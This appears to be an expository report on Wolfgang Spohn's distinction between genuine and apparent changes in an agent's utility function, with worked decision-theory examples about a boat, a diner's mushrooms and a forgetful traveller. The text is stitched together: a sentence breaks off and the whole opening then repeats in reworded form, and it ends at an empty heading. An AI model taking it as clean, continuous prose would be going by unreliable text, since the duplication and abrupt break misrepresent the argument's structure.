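# Genuine and apparent changes in an agent's intrinsic utility function

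## Decision models and what "intrinsic utility" means in them

Decision theory represents a person's beliefs as probabilities and her wants as numbers called utilities, and uses both to work out which action is best for her. Suppose a woman who has ordered coffee after dinner for years begins to order tea. She may have come to believe that coffee at that hour disrupts her sleep, while caring about sleep and the taste of coffee as much as before. Or her beliefs may be unchanged, and she may now like coffee less. A model that lists only the two drinks will show a lower utility for coffee in both cases.

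A change in a model's utilities is apparent when it results from changes of belief or value about things the model leaves out, and genuine when it cannot be explained that way. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn gave the distinction these names in *Strategic Rationality* (1999), number 24 in the reports of a research group on logic in philosophy. Part of the idea goes back to a book he wrote two decades earlier.

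### What the model contains

Spohn takes his model from Peter Fishburn's *Decision and Value Theory* (1964). A variable in the model is a set of at least two possible values. The model has action variables, A, whose values the agent chooses, and occurrence variables, X, whose values she doesn't choose but can sometimes influence by what she does. Together they make up the model's frame, V = A ∪ X. A history, v, consists of one value for every variable in V, so it is complete only relative to the frame.

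The agent's beliefs then enter as a family of probability measures, one for each course of action. The measure $P_a$ gives her view of how likely the various histories are if she takes course a, so that $P_a(a) = 1$. Her own actions get no probabilities beyond this, because Spohn thinks it a mistake to build forecasts of an action into the deliberation that is supposed to produce it. Her wants enter as a utility function U, which assigns a number to every history. The expected utility of a course of action is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

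$$EU(a) = \sum_{v} U(v)\,P_a(v)$$

If she had to commit to a whole course of action now, it would be rational to choose one that maximizes this sum.

In *Decision Theory*, a survey of the field, Johanna Thoma gives the example of an agent deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. There is one action variable (boat or home) and one occurrence variable (the boat is seaworthy or it is not), which makes four histories. A year on the boat has utility 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while a year at home has utility 100 either way. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. Living on it therefore has expected utility 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying home, so the agent should go.

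A single probability would have been enough here, since her decision does not affect the hull, but in other cases it would not be. Spohn (1978), in *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* ("Foundations of Decision Theory"), describes an exam candidate who must write on one of two topics and cares only about passing. He should choose the topic that gives him the better chance. The classic model, which Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), cannot express this directly, because it assigns probabilities only to states of the world that do not depend on the action. One can add states such as "he would pass with the first topic and fail with the second", but with m actions and r outcomes there are $r^m$ of these, and it is far from clear what the probability of such a conditional is. Fishburn's version needs only two numbers, the chance of passing given each topic.

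### Learning and planning

When an agent becomes certain of an event e, the standard rule for revising her probabilities is conditionalization. Her new probability for any event h is her old probability for h given e, $P'(h) = P(h \mid e)$, which is the old probability of h and e together divided by the old probability of e.

Suppose the would-be sailor in Thoma's example consults a surveyor, free of charge, before she decides. (The surveyor and the numbers are added here and are not from Thoma.) The surveyor passes 80% of sound boats and 20% of unsound ones, so her probability that this boat will pass is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If it passes, her probability that it is sound rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If it fails, that probability falls to 0.2. Living on the boat then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 20 = 164 after a pass and 56 after a fail. Staying at home still has a utility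 of 100.

So she should go if he passes the boat and stay if he fails it. A plan of this kind, which makes a later action depend on what happens, is a strategy. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 164 + 0.5 × 100 = 132, better than either course of action she could have fixed in advance. In general, if $s_x$ is the course of action that strategy s produces when events turn out as x, then

$$EU(s) = \sum_{x} U(s_x, x)\,P_{s_x}(x)$$

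Evidence is often less definite than a surveyor's pass. In his 1978 book, Spohn imagines following the Stuttgart Kickers, a football club in danger of relegation. He gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of winning, drawing and losing a crucial match, and thinks their chances of staying up after each result would be 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. His overall probability that they stay up is therefore 0.51. If he learns that they drew, ordinary conditionalization lowers this to 0.4. But suppose he turns the radio on late and hears only that the Kickers have conceded three goals. He is still not certain of any result, but his probabilities for the three shift, say to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Richard Jeffrey's generalized rule keeps the probability of staying up given each result fixed and weights it by the new probability of that result, which gives 0.33 overall.

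U does not change in any of these examples. The surveyor's pass raised the expected utility of sailing from 110 to 164, but the sailor's utilities for the four histories stayed the same. The model is meant to represent her beliefs with probabilities and her desires with U, so if her choice changes because she has learned about the hull, the change appears in her probabilities.

Spohn himself was interested in plans that allow for more than the agent learning new information. He calls the agent's options, probabilities and utilities at a given time her "decision situation". He wants strategies to depend on her later decision situation, since by then she may have forgotten things, got drunk or acquired other tastes. Once such changes are possible, maximizing expected utility in the form above is no longer generally the right rule.

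### Intrinsic relative to a frame

Spohn calls U the agent's intrinsic utility function because the model takes its values as given and does not compute them as expectations of anything else. He adds that intrinsicality in this sense "is not an absolute, but a relative notion". The utilities are intrinsic within V but may well be expected utilities with respect to variables outside V.

In the boat example, as Thoma notes, the sailor will also care whether she has enough money for the year, and the model has no variable for money. Suppose (the numbers are again this report's own) that a year on a sound boat is worth 300 to her with enough money and 100 without, and that she thinks the two equally likely. The original figure of 200 was then an average of these values. If she now inherits enough money to be certain of having it, her intrinsic utility for a year on a sound boat rises from 200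 to 300 in the original frame. In a wider frame that adds money to the old variables, her utilities stay the same and only the probability that she will have enough money changes.

Philosophers usually use "intrinsic" very differently, to say that a person wants something for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Happiness is the standard example, and money is the standard example of something wanted as a means. In Spohn's sense, money has intrinsic utility in any model that stops at the payout. If the model is extended to include what the money will buy, the utility of the payout becomes an expectation. So one cannot infer from something's inclusion in U that the agent wants it for its own sake, or from a change in U that her ends have changed.

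In the 1978 book, Spohn already argues that the subjective value of a state holds only relative to the variables of the model in use, though he does not yet have the later names for the two kinds of change. He finds the same relativity in ordinary talk. Someone might say that a juicy steak would be lovely if it were not so expensive. Someone might find this afternoon's match attractive, but not in this weather, yet still prefer it to coffee with the mother-in-law, and like it more if a friend came along. The speaker's valuation of the afternoon changes as they consider more or fewer of the circumstances.

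Spohn argues against simply dividing values into basic ones and expectations. One state can have many expected values, depending on which further variables one takes the expectation over, and each serves as a basic value in the model that leaves those variables out. He prefers to speak only of value relative to a set of variables, and he regards the old distinction between "good as an end" and "good as a means" as an extremely crude attempt to capture the same phenomenon. It also follows that desires involve beliefs from the start, since most of the utilities in any manageable model are averages over what the model omits.

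The remarks about steak and football seem to me to prove rather less than this — 

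## Decision models and what "intrinsic utility" means in them

Decision theory represents a person's beliefs as probabilities and her wants as numbers called utilities, and uses both to work out which action is best for her. Suppose a woman who has ordered coffee after dinner for years starts ordering tea. She may have come to believe that coffee at that hour keeps her awake, while caring about sleep and the taste of coffee as much as before. Or her beliefs may not have changed, and she may now care less for coffee. A model that lists only the two drinks will assign coffee a lower utility than before in both cases.

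A change in a model's utilities is apparent when it results from changes in the agent's beliefs or values about things the model leaves out. It is genuine when it can't be explained this way. Wolfgang Spohn named this distinction in *Strategic Rationality* (1999), though part of the idea goes back to a book he wrote two decades earlier.

### What the model contains

Spohn takes his model from Peter Fishburn's *Decision and Value Theory* (1964). It has two sets of variables, where a variable is a set of at least two possible values. The agent chooses the values of the action variables, A. She does not choose the values of the occurrence variables, X, though her actions sometimes influence them. Together, the two sets form the model's frame, V = A ∪ X. A history, v, assigns one value to every variable in V, so it describes everything the frame covers and nothing else.

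The agent's beliefs then enter as a family of probability measures, one for each course of action. The measure $P_a$ gives her view of how likely the various histories are if she takes course a, so that $P_a(a) = 1$. Her own actions get no probabilities beyond this, because Spohn thinks it a mistake to build forecasts of an action into the deliberation that should produce it. Her wants enter as a utility function U, which assigns a number to every history. The expected utility of a course of action is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

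$$EU(a) = \sum_{v} U(v)\,P_a(v)$$

If she had to fix her whole course of action now, it would be rational to choose one that maximizes this sum.

Johanna Thoma's survey *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean. The example has one action variable (boat or home) and one occurrence variable (the boat is seaworthy or it is not), which makes four histories. A year on a seaworthy boat has utility 200, a year on an unseaworthy one has utility 20, and a year at home has utility 100 whether or not the boat is seaworthy. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. Living on it therefore has expected utility 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, compared with 100 for staying home, so she should go.

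A single probability would have been enough here, since her decision does not affect the hull, but other cases need more. Spohn (1978), in *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* ("Foundations of Decision Theory"), describes an exam candidate who must write on one of two topics and cares only about passing. He should take the topic that gives him the better chance. The classic model, which Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), cannot express this directly, because it attaches probabilities only to states of the world that do not depend on the action. It can handle the case if we add states such as "he would pass with the first topic and fail with the second". But with m actions and r outcomes there are $r^m$ of these states, and it is far from clear what the probability of such a conditional is. Fishburn's version needs only two numbers, the chance of passing given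 each topic.

### Learning and planning

When an agent becomes certain of something, the standard rule for revising her probabilities is conditionalization. Her new probability for any event h is her old probability for h given what she has learned, e. That is, $P'(h) = P(h \mid e)$, the old probability of h and e together divided by the old probability of e.

We can extend Thoma's example, using invented numbers, by letting the would-be sailor consult a surveyor for free before she decides. The surveyor passes 80% of sound boats and 20% of unsound ones, so she expects him to pass this boat with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If he passes it, her probability that it is sound rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If he fails it, that probability falls to 0.2. Living on the boat then has expected utility 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 20 = 164 after a pass and 56 after a fail. Staying at home still has utility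 100.

So she should go if he passes the boat and stay if he fails it. A plan of this kind, which makes a later action depend on what happens, is a strategy. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 164 + 0.5 × 100 = 132, better than either course of action she could have fixed in advance. In general, if $s_x$ is the course of action that strategy s produces when events turn out as x, then

$$EU(s) = \sum_{x} U(s_x, x)\,P_{s_x}(x)$$

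Evidence is often less definite than a surveyor's pass. In his 1978 book, Spohn imagines himself following the Stuttgart Kickers, a football club in danger of relegation. He gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of winning, drawing and losing a crucial match, and thinks their chance of staying up would then be 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. His overall probability that they stay up is therefore 0.51. If he learns that they drew, ordinary conditionalization lowers it to 0.4. But suppose he turns the radio on late and hears only that the Kickers have conceded three goals. He still isn't certain of any result, but his probabilities for the three results shift, say to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Richard Jeffrey's generalized rule leaves the chance of staying up given each result unchanged and weights these chances by the new probabilities, which gives an overall probability of 0.33.

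The sailor's U has not changed. The surveyor's pass raised the expected utility of sailing from 110 to 164, but U still assigns the same numbers to the four histories. If she chooses differently because of what she learned about the hull, the model should represent that as a change in her probabilities.

Spohn himself was interested in plans that allow for changes in the agent besides learning new information. He calls the agent's options, probabilities and utilities at a given time her decision situation. He wants strategies to depend on the decision situation she will later be in, since by then she may have forgotten things, got drunk or acquired other tastes. Once such changes are possible, maximizing expected utility in the form above is no longer always the right rule.

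### Intrinsic relative to a frame

Spohn calls U the agent's intrinsic utility function because the model takes its values as given and does not compute them as expectations of anything else. He adds that intrinsicality in this use "is not an absolute, but a relative notion". The utilities are intrinsic within V but may well be expected utilities with respect to variables that V does not contain.

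As Thoma remarks, the sailor will also care whether she has enough money for the year, and the model has no variable for money. Suppose (the numbers are again this report's own) that a year on a sound boat is worth 300 to her with enough money and 100 without, and that she thinks the two equally likely. The figure of 200 was then an average of these two values. If she inherits enough money for the year, her intrinsic utility for a year on a sound boat rises from 200 to 300 in the original frame. In a wider frame that adds money to the old variables, her utilities stay the same and only the probability that she has enough money changes.

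Philosophers usually mean something very different by "intrinsic". In the usual sense, a person values something intrinsically if she wants it for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Happiness is the standard example, while money is the standard example of something valued as a means. In Spohn's sense, money has intrinsic utility in any model that stops at the payout. If the model is extended to include what the money will buy, the utility of the payout becomes an expectation. So we cannot infer that an agent wants something for its own sake from its place in U, or that her ends have changed from a change in U.

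Spohn's 1978 book already argues that the subjective value of a state holds only relative to the variables of the model in use. He finds the same relativity in ordinary talk. Someone might say that a juicy steak would be lovely if it were not so expensive. Or he might say that this afternoon's match is attractive, but not in this weather, then add that it may still be better than coffee with the mother-in-law, and certainly would be if a friend came along. The speaker revalues the same afternoon as he considers more of its circumstances.

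Spohn does not simply divide values into basic ones and expectations, because one state can have many expected values, depending on which further variables one takes the expectation over, and each serves as a basic value in a model that omits those variables. He would rather speak only of value relative to a set of variables, and he regards the old distinction between "good as an end" and "good as a means" as an extremely crude attempt to capture the same phenomenon. It also follows that desires have beliefs mixed into them from the start, since the utilities in a reduced model are generally averages over the variables it omits.

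The steak and football match examples are good evidence that people move between narrower and wider descriptions of one option, but they are no evidence against people wanting some things for their own sake. Spohn's model is compatible with there being such things, though it doesn't identify them.

### Small worlds

If a model's frame left nothing out, whether a change in U counts as genuine would no longer depend on the choice of frame. Savage considered such a frame. He asked whether a model for a person interested in the only brown egg in a dozen should cover the egg or the dozen. The larger choice does no harm in principle, so a single frame could serve every purpose if it were large enough, such as the entire past, present and future history of the universe. Each person would then have a single decision to make about how to live the rest of her life. Every change in U would be genuine,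 because none could come from outside the frame.

Savage knew that nobody can use such a model. People instead solve problems in "small worlds" cut out of the grand one, and he suspected that choosing a small world might be "a matter of judgment and experience" for which no sharp general principles exist. Spohn gives the example of a man choosing between an emerald and a sapphire ring for his lover. He does not know whether she already owns an emerald ring or whether she already owns a sapphire one, so there are four possible states. If the model also includes whether she is married, there are eight. The four-state model assigns a single value to the outcome "she now has her first emerald ring", but in the eight-state model that outcome is a gamble, because a married woman might have to wear the ring in secret. Its value in the four-state model should be the expected value of that gamble.

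Effort is one reason to keep a decision model small. Thoma gives another, which is that a theory forbids very little if it lets outcomes be refined without limit. Someone who prefers b to a, c to b and a to c violates a basic axiom of decision theory. But the cycle disappears if a is split into "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c". Thoma reports John Broome's remedy, which is to add requirements of rationality that forbid a strict preference between some outcomes that differ only in such ways.

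A small model may also lead to a choice that the larger one would not. The boat example shows how (worked here). The overall chance of having enough money is still even, but making a boat sound is now expensive, so the chance is one in four if the boat is sound and three in four if it is not. Money makes no difference to the other histories. Savage's recipe values a small-world outcome by its expectation over the larger world as a whole, which still gives 200 for a year on a sound boat and 110 for going. But when the boat is sound, money is usually short, so the year is worth 0.25 × 300 + 0.75 × 100 = 150. Going is then worth 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 20 = 85, and she should stay at home.

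James Joyce, whose discussion Thoma follows, holds that an agent rationally relies on a small model to the extent that she is justified in believing that the large one would give the same solution. He argues that Jeffrey's version of decision theory meets this condition, provided the agent evaluates the coarse outcomes correctly, and that Savage's in general does not. In the example, a correct evaluation would have put 150 in the small model from the beginning. Thoma is more permissive than Joyce, holding that an agent may do well to use the small model even when she is fairly sure that the large one would give a different answer, if the small model's answer is close enough and she saves herself the trouble of solving the large one.

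All this assumes that the agent has the larger model. In *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* (2012), Brian Kim denies that human beings could have a rational standard of evaluation covering everything they might care about. On his view, people construct the beliefs and desires they deliberate with case by case, in light of their current goal, and these are distinct from their stable background attitudes. If he is right, the sailor, the coffee drinker and the man with the ring may have had no settled utilities for money, sleep or secrecy from which they derived the numbers in the smaller model. One could still write down a wider frame that represents a given change as a change of belief, but this mathematical description would not show whether the agent's change really came about that way.

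## Apparent changes: beliefs about what the model leaves out

In the boat example, the sailor's beliefs about money helped determine the utility of a year on a sound boat, though the model had no variable for money. This happens whenever a model omits something the agent cares about and is uncertain of, and it is how apparent changes arise. Spohn describes the relation between the two frames only in words. This report adds the formula, proofs and mushroom example below to spell it out.

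### The link between the frames

Let V be the narrow frame, Z the variables it omits, and U* the agent's utility function in the wider frame that contains both. A history v in the narrow frame leaves the values of Z open, so it corresponds to several histories (v, z) in the wider one. Its utility is the average of theirs, with each z weighted by its probability given v:

$$U(v) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid v)\,U^*(v,z)$$

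The agent's course of action a is part of v, so P here is her measure $P_a$ for that course.

These are the right weights because they preserve the expected utility of every action. In the wider frame, the expected utility of a is a sum over all pairs of v and z. Since $P_a(v,z) = P_a(v)\,P_a(z \mid v)$, we can group the terms by v:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{v,z} P_a(v,z)\,U^*(v,z) = \sum_{v} P_a(v)\Big[\sum_{z} P_a(z \mid v)\,U^*(v,z)\Big]$$

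The bracketed expression is U(v), so the narrow model ranks the actions as the wide one does. With any other number for v, the narrow model would give the wrong expected utility for an action certain to lead to v.

U(v) therefore depends on the agent's beliefs about Z and on her utilities in the wider frame. Neither appears in the narrow model, and a change in either can change U.

Suppose a diner is choosing between a mushroom dish and a soup, and the model of her choice includes only these two options, not whether the mushrooms are fresh. The dish is worth 10 to her if the mushrooms are fresh and −20 if they are spoiled, while the soup is worth 4 either way. She is 90% sure that the mushrooms are fresh, so the dish has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and she prefers it. Then she hears a warning about the kitchen's refrigerator, and her probability falls to 70%. The dish's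 expected utility drops to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so she now prefers the soup. Her utilities for fresh and spoiled mushrooms haven't changed, but someone who saw only the two-option model might well conclude that she likes mushrooms less than before.

The probabilities in the formula are conditional on the whole history, including the action, which matters when two actions offer the same prizes at the same odds. Two lottery tickets might each pay £100 with probability one half, one if the buyer's employer goes bankrupt and the other if it survives (worked here). An extra £100 is worth 10 to her if she has lost her job and 4 if she hasn't, so the tickets are worth 5 and 2. If a model describes each ticket only by its prizes and odds, the two are identical, and no single utility for £100 will fit both. In Spohn's model, a history includes which ticket she bought, so £100 can have a different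 utility in each case.

*Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (*Management Science*, 1992) shows that Savage's axioms do not imply that an agent should maximize expected utility within a small world unless the lotteries in different small worlds are probabilistically independent. Without independence, the axioms lead to a more complicated rule, whose special cases include a model that others had proposed to capture elation and disappointment. So a person who seems to depart from expected utility in a narrow model may be maximizing expected utility in a wider one.

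### What learning can change

Suppose we add a food inspector's report to the diner's frame, but still leave out freshness. Of every 30 baskets of mushrooms like the one in the kitchen, 27 are fresh and 3 are spoiled. The inspector has time to certify only 20 of the fresh baskets and puts a warning on the remaining 10 baskets, 7 of which are fresh. A certificate therefore has probability 2/3 and proves that the mushrooms are fresh, while a warning has probability 1/3 and leaves a 70% chance that they are.

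In this frame, the dish is worth 10 with a certificate and 1 with a warning. Its expected utility before the report is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1 = 7. If a warning comes, the expected utility falls to 1, but the histories still have utilities of 10 and 1. In the frame that contains only the choice of dish, the same warning changes U itself from 7 to 1.

In general, learning the value of a variable inside the frame never changes the frame's utilities. Suppose the agent learns e, and e concerns only variables in V. Any history v that is compatible with e already specifies that e is true, so v and e together say no more than v alone. It follows that

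$$P(z \mid v, e) = P(z \mid v)$$

for every z. The weights in the linking formula stay the same, and so does U(v). The histories that e rules out now have probability zero, so their utilities no longer affect her choice.

The result also holds for the less definite evidence that Jeffrey's rule covers, such as the late radio report about the football match. If the evidence bears directly only on variables in V, the rule multiplies the probabilities of v and (v, z) by the same factor, so their ratio, P(z | v), does not change.

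Evidence from outside the frame may also leave U unchanged. The sailor's model did not include the surveyor's report, but it did include the condition of the hull, which the report was evidence about. Once we specify whether the boat is sound, the report provides no further information about money or anything else she cares about. Learning changes the utility of a history only if the evidence would still give the agent information about Z after she knew that the history was true.

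The proof assumes that learning does not alter U*. Decision theorists often make a related assumption, called Invariance, that the desirability of a proposition does not depend on whether it is true. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* points out that Jeffrey and Joyce both accept a thesis that implies Invariance. David Lewis also relied on it when he argued against the view that a rational agent desires a proposition exactly as much as she believes it to be desirable. Some cases seem to be counterexamples. A man who has longed for a promotion may care less about it once he knows that he has it. If the promotion is in the frame, learning that he has it cannot by itself have lowered its utility. He must also have changed his mind about what comes with the job, or have come to value some of it differently.

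### Today's utility as an average of tomorrow's

The diner cannot know in advance whether the report will raise or lower the value of the dish. The dish will be worth 10 to her if the report proves the mushrooms fresh and 1 if it contains a warning. The average of these values, weighted by 2/3 and 1/3, is 7, the dish's current value to her.

This is no accident of the numbers. Suppose she will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive pieces of evidence e, will conditionalize on it, and will keep the same utilities in the wider frame. Write $U_e(v)$ for the utility that v will have after she learns e. Then

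$$\sum_{e} P(e \mid v)\,U_e(v) = \sum_{e}\sum_{z} P(e \mid v)\,P(z \mid v,e)\,U^*(v,z) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid v)\,U^*(v,z) = U(v)$$

The middle step holds because P(e | v) P(z | v, e) = P(z, e | v), and summing over e gives P(z | v).

The average uses the probability of the evidence given the history, which may differ from its overall probability. Once the sailor finds out whether she has enough money, a year on a sound boat will be worth either 300 or 100 to her. These values should be weighted by her chances of having or not having the money if the boat is sound, rather than by her even chances overall. For the diner the two probabilities are the same, because ordering the dish gives her no evidence about what the inspector will report.

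So an agent who expects only to learn cannot also expect her utilities to move in a particular direction. If the diner is certain that tomorrow's evidence will make her think less of the dish, she already has reason to think less of it. (The report may still be worth waiting for, since it could change what she orders.)

We can use this to catch mistakes in learning. Suppose that exactly one of three baskets is spoiled and that the diner's mushrooms will come from basket A (our example). She thinks that A is fresh with probability 2/3, so the dish's expected utility is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (−20) = 0. The cook knows which basket is spoiled. She asks him to name a fresh basket other than hers, and he names B. If she simply conditionalizes on "B is fresh", her probability that A is fresh falls to 1/2 and the dish's expected utility falls to −5. But the same reasoning would have led her to −5 if he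 had named C. She could therefore have predicted the fall before he spoke, so her update must be wrong.

Her mistake was to conditionalize on what the cook told her and ignore how he came to say it. If C is the spoiled basket, he has to name B. If A is the spoiled one, he can name either B or C, and we can suppose he picks at random. If she takes this into account, the probability that A is spoiled remains 1/3 and the dish remains worth 0. This is a version of the three prisoners puzzle, which Spohn mentions in discussing Matthias Hild's work. Hild argues that conditionalization rests on the hidden assumption that, given the observed fact, the agent's coming to believe it is not further evidence about anything else.

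The averaging of utilities follows from what Spohn calls the iteration principle. According to this principle, an agent's present probability for an event is the average of the probabilities she might later give it, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to arrive at each. Spohn notes that this is equivalent to Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, according to which her present probability for an event, given that she will later assign it probability p, should be p.

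Spohn thinks that both principles have clear counterexamples, but that all of them involve changes for the worse, such as loss of memory. He accepts Jeffrey's proposal to restrict the principles to changes that the agent regards as rational. Van Fraassen defended reflection even in cases like memory loss, partly by suggesting that the opinion someone reaches after such a change may not really be hers, because her mental life has ceased or paused. Spohn replies that this makes personal identity too narrow. It does seem a lot to accept in order to keep the principle, since a woman who forgets a warning over lunch is plainly the same woman at dinner.

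### Forgetting, wishful thinking and new concepts

Suppose the diner hears the warning at lunch and has forgotten it by the evening. Her probability that the mushrooms are fresh rises back from 70% to 90%, and the dish's value to her rises from 1 back to 7. Her utilities in the wider frame again do not change. But if she knows at lunch that she will forget, she can predict that the dish will be worth 7 to her in the evening while rightly valuing it at 1 now. The averaging rule fails because she does not expect to learn anything.

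A predictable drift is therefore a sign that something other than learning is going on, but the absence of drift is much weaker evidence of learning. Spohn's *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (2009) describes a traveller who knows that his train leaves at either 8 or 11 in the morning and thinks the two times equally likely. If he doesn't write them down, there is a 50% chance that he will still remember both the next day, a 25% chance that he will remember only 8 and be convinced of it, and a 25% chance that he will remember only 11 and be convinced of that.

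Going to the station late is worth −10 to him if the train leaves at 8, since he will miss it, and 2 if it leaves at 11. In a frame that contains only the time he sets out, going late is worth −4 tonight. By morning it will be worth −10, 2 or −4, depending on what he remembers. The average of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.25 × (−10) + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × (−4) = −4. This equals tonight's value, as it would if he had been learning.

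Spohn built the case to have this feature. He also describes a patient who can take a test for a serious disease, where the test has a 50% chance of settling the matter. The patient would be learning and the traveller would be forgetting, but Spohn gives them exactly the same probabilities and utilities. He admits that forgetting does not usually satisfy the averaging rule, but one case is enough to show that an agent can satisfy it without learning anything.

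In wishful thinking, what the agent wants affects what she believes. Suppose the diner has looked forward to the dish all week and, with no new evidence, raises her probability that the mushrooms are fresh from 90% to 95%. The dish's utility then rises from 7 to 8.5. Her wish for fresh mushrooms now counts twice, once in the utility of 10 and again in the probability that multiplies it. Spohn also lists hallucinations, drugs, persuasion and brainwashing as possible causes of bad changes in belief. Each could change the utilities in a narrow model in the same way.

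Spohn suspects that rational constraints apply even to forgetting. Someone who has forgotten when her bus leaves still has her general knowledge of public transport. Spohn finds it plausible that she should use Jeffrey's rule to adjust her other beliefs to her new uncertainty about the departure time. On that view, a person can rationally work out the consequences of a lapse, even though the lapse itself was not an improvement.

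A harder case is a diner who has never considered that mushrooms might spoil. She values the dish at 10 until someone explains the risk, and then at 7. The linking formula gives the 7 but not the 10, because she had no probabilities for freshness before the explanation. Spohn treats additions to a frame separately, as conceptual changes. If a new distinction matters only to the agent's beliefs, he expects each of the more detailed histories to have the same utility as the old history it refines. Freshness also affects her utilities, since it divides the dish into one outcome worth 10 and another worth −20. Spohn also points out that nobody can foresee a specific conceptual change, because foreseeing it would require already having the concept. So the averaging rule does not apply to this diner either.

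Spohn's definition of apparent changes seems to me to fit agents who have simplified a larger model better than agents who, like this diner, never had one. The definition refers to a wider frame "left implicit", which suggests that the agent already had attitudes to the things her model omitted, and this diner had none. If Kim is right that people construct many of their attitudes as they deliberate, such cases would be common. Still, it would be misleading to call this a change of taste, because she doesn't mind food poisoning any more than she did before.

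### Changes of value in the wider frame

The diner's beliefs may also stay the same while her utilities in the wider frame change. If her utility for fresh mushrooms falls from 10 to 5 and she is still 90% sure that they are fresh, the dish's expected utility falls to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5, and she again prefers the soup. By Spohn's definition, this is also an apparent change.

The word "apparent" is slightly awkward here, because the diner really does care less for fresh mushrooms. The change only appears to concern the dish as such, when it actually concerns one of the two outcomes that the narrow model treats as one. If nothing in a still wider frame explains why the utility of fresh mushrooms has fallen to 5, the change is genuine relative to a frame that includes freshness, but still apparent relative to the frame that contains only the dish.

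Strictly, whether a change is genuine or apparent depends on the frame, as does whether a utility is intrinsic. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) divide preferences into fundamental ones and those that derive from other preferences together with beliefs. A derived preference can change because the beliefs change or because the preferences behind it do. For example, someone who prefers wealth to poverty will prefer the lottery ticket in your left hand if she learns that it will win. She may lose that preference if she stops preferring wealth to poverty.

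The distinction between apparent and genuine changes therefore differs from the distinction between changes of belief and changes of value. In his 2009 paper, Spohn calls preference changes "extrinsic" if beliefs cause them and "intrinsic" otherwise. In these terms, the warning causes an extrinsic change. The fall from 10 to 5 is intrinsic if no change of belief caused it, even though it produces an apparent change in the utility of the dish.

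Richard Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, separates the possible causes more finely. His simplest model explains every change of preference by new information and holds the agent's fundamental beliefs and desires fixed. The second also lets her prior beliefs change, and the third lets her fundamental desires change too. New information alone can explain the warning case. The wishful diner has no new information, so explaining her case requires a change in prior beliefs. Explaining the fall from 10 to 5 requires a change in desires if there is no further information behind it.

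We cannot tell from the narrow utilities which of these has happened. The dish would also be worth 2.5 if fresh mushrooms were still worth 10 but the diner were now only 75% sure they were fresh, since 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−20) = 2.5. We could ask what the dish would be worth to her if she knew the mushrooms were fresh. She would answer 10 if only her beliefs had changed and 5 if only her values had. The question helps because it fixes the omitted variable, but we must already suspect that freshness matters to ask it.

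If both have changed, there may be no single answer to how much of the fall each one caused. Suppose her probability drops to 70% and the value of fresh mushrooms drops to 5. The dish is then worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−20) = −2.5, which is 9.5 less than before. If we change the probability first, belief accounts for 6 of the fall and value for 3.5. If we change the value first, value accounts for 4.5 and belief for 5. The split depends on the order because a fall in the value of fresh mushrooms matters less when she is less likely to get them.

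### When an apparent change is acceptable

Spohn says little about apparent changes in their own right, because he thinks the acceptability of an apparent change depends completely on the acceptability of the change behind it in the wider frame. In his 2009 paper, he similarly holds that preferences for means change rationally to the extent that the beliefs behind them do.

Spohn assesses the change behind it by the agent's own judgement of which decision situations are better to decide from. He calls these superior, and a change towards one is favourable. Learning normally moves the agent to a superior situation, and forgetting to an inferior one. The inspector's warning is therefore favourable, even though it lowers the dish's utility from 7 to 1 and spoils the diner's plans. Wishful thinking is unfavourable, even though it raises the dish's utility to 8.5. An unfounded suspicion about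 the cook might also lower the utility to 1, but that change would be unfavourable.

We can't tell whether a change of belief is favourable from its mathematical form alone. A wild change could happen to satisfy conditionalization or the reflection principle, as the traveller's forgetting does. Spohn says changes of this form are favourable when, and because, we think the world has informed us of something. So the diner has to consider both her new probability and where it came from.

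Even information may be unwelcome. Spohn mentions parents who would rather not know their child's sex before the birth, and a friend's diary that one ought not to read. We could say that reading the diary leaves someone better informed but has a drawback, such as remorse, or that it puts her in an inferior position however much she learns. Spohn is unsure which is right. If she reads it and finds her friend's company less attractive because of it, her attitude to that loss of interest should follow her attitude to having read the diary.

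A change of value in the wider frame may need a further explanation before the agent can assess it. The value the diner places on fresh mushrooms might have fallen from 10 to 5 because she learned that picking them damages the forest. Her new attitude is then as acceptable as her new belief about the forest. If she has just grown tired of mushrooms, no change of belief explains the drop, and she has to judge the change of taste itself.

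Spohn's principle also assumes that the narrow utilities correctly average the wider ones, but people can get this average wrong. A diner who hears the warning, believes it, and still treats the dish as worth 7 has made a sound change in the wider frame but has not carried it over to the narrow one. Forgetting can produce the opposite mismatch. Suppose the warning lowered the dish's value to 1, and by evening she has forgotten the warning but still feels that the mushrooms are a bad choice. Her present beliefs would support a value of 7, so by the principle her reluctance is an error. But it preserves what she learned at lunch, and she would be worse off if she corrected it.

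## Genuine changes, and experiences that both inform and change

The diner who has grown tired of mushrooms has neither learned nor forgotten anything about them. Her change in taste is genuine in Spohn's sense because nothing in a wider frame explains it.

This definition works by exclusion, so a judgment that a change is genuine can always be revised. The diner might discover next month that the kitchen had switched to a cheaper variety of mushroom. Her apparent boredom would then have been a response to something left out of the model.

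### Where genuine changes come from

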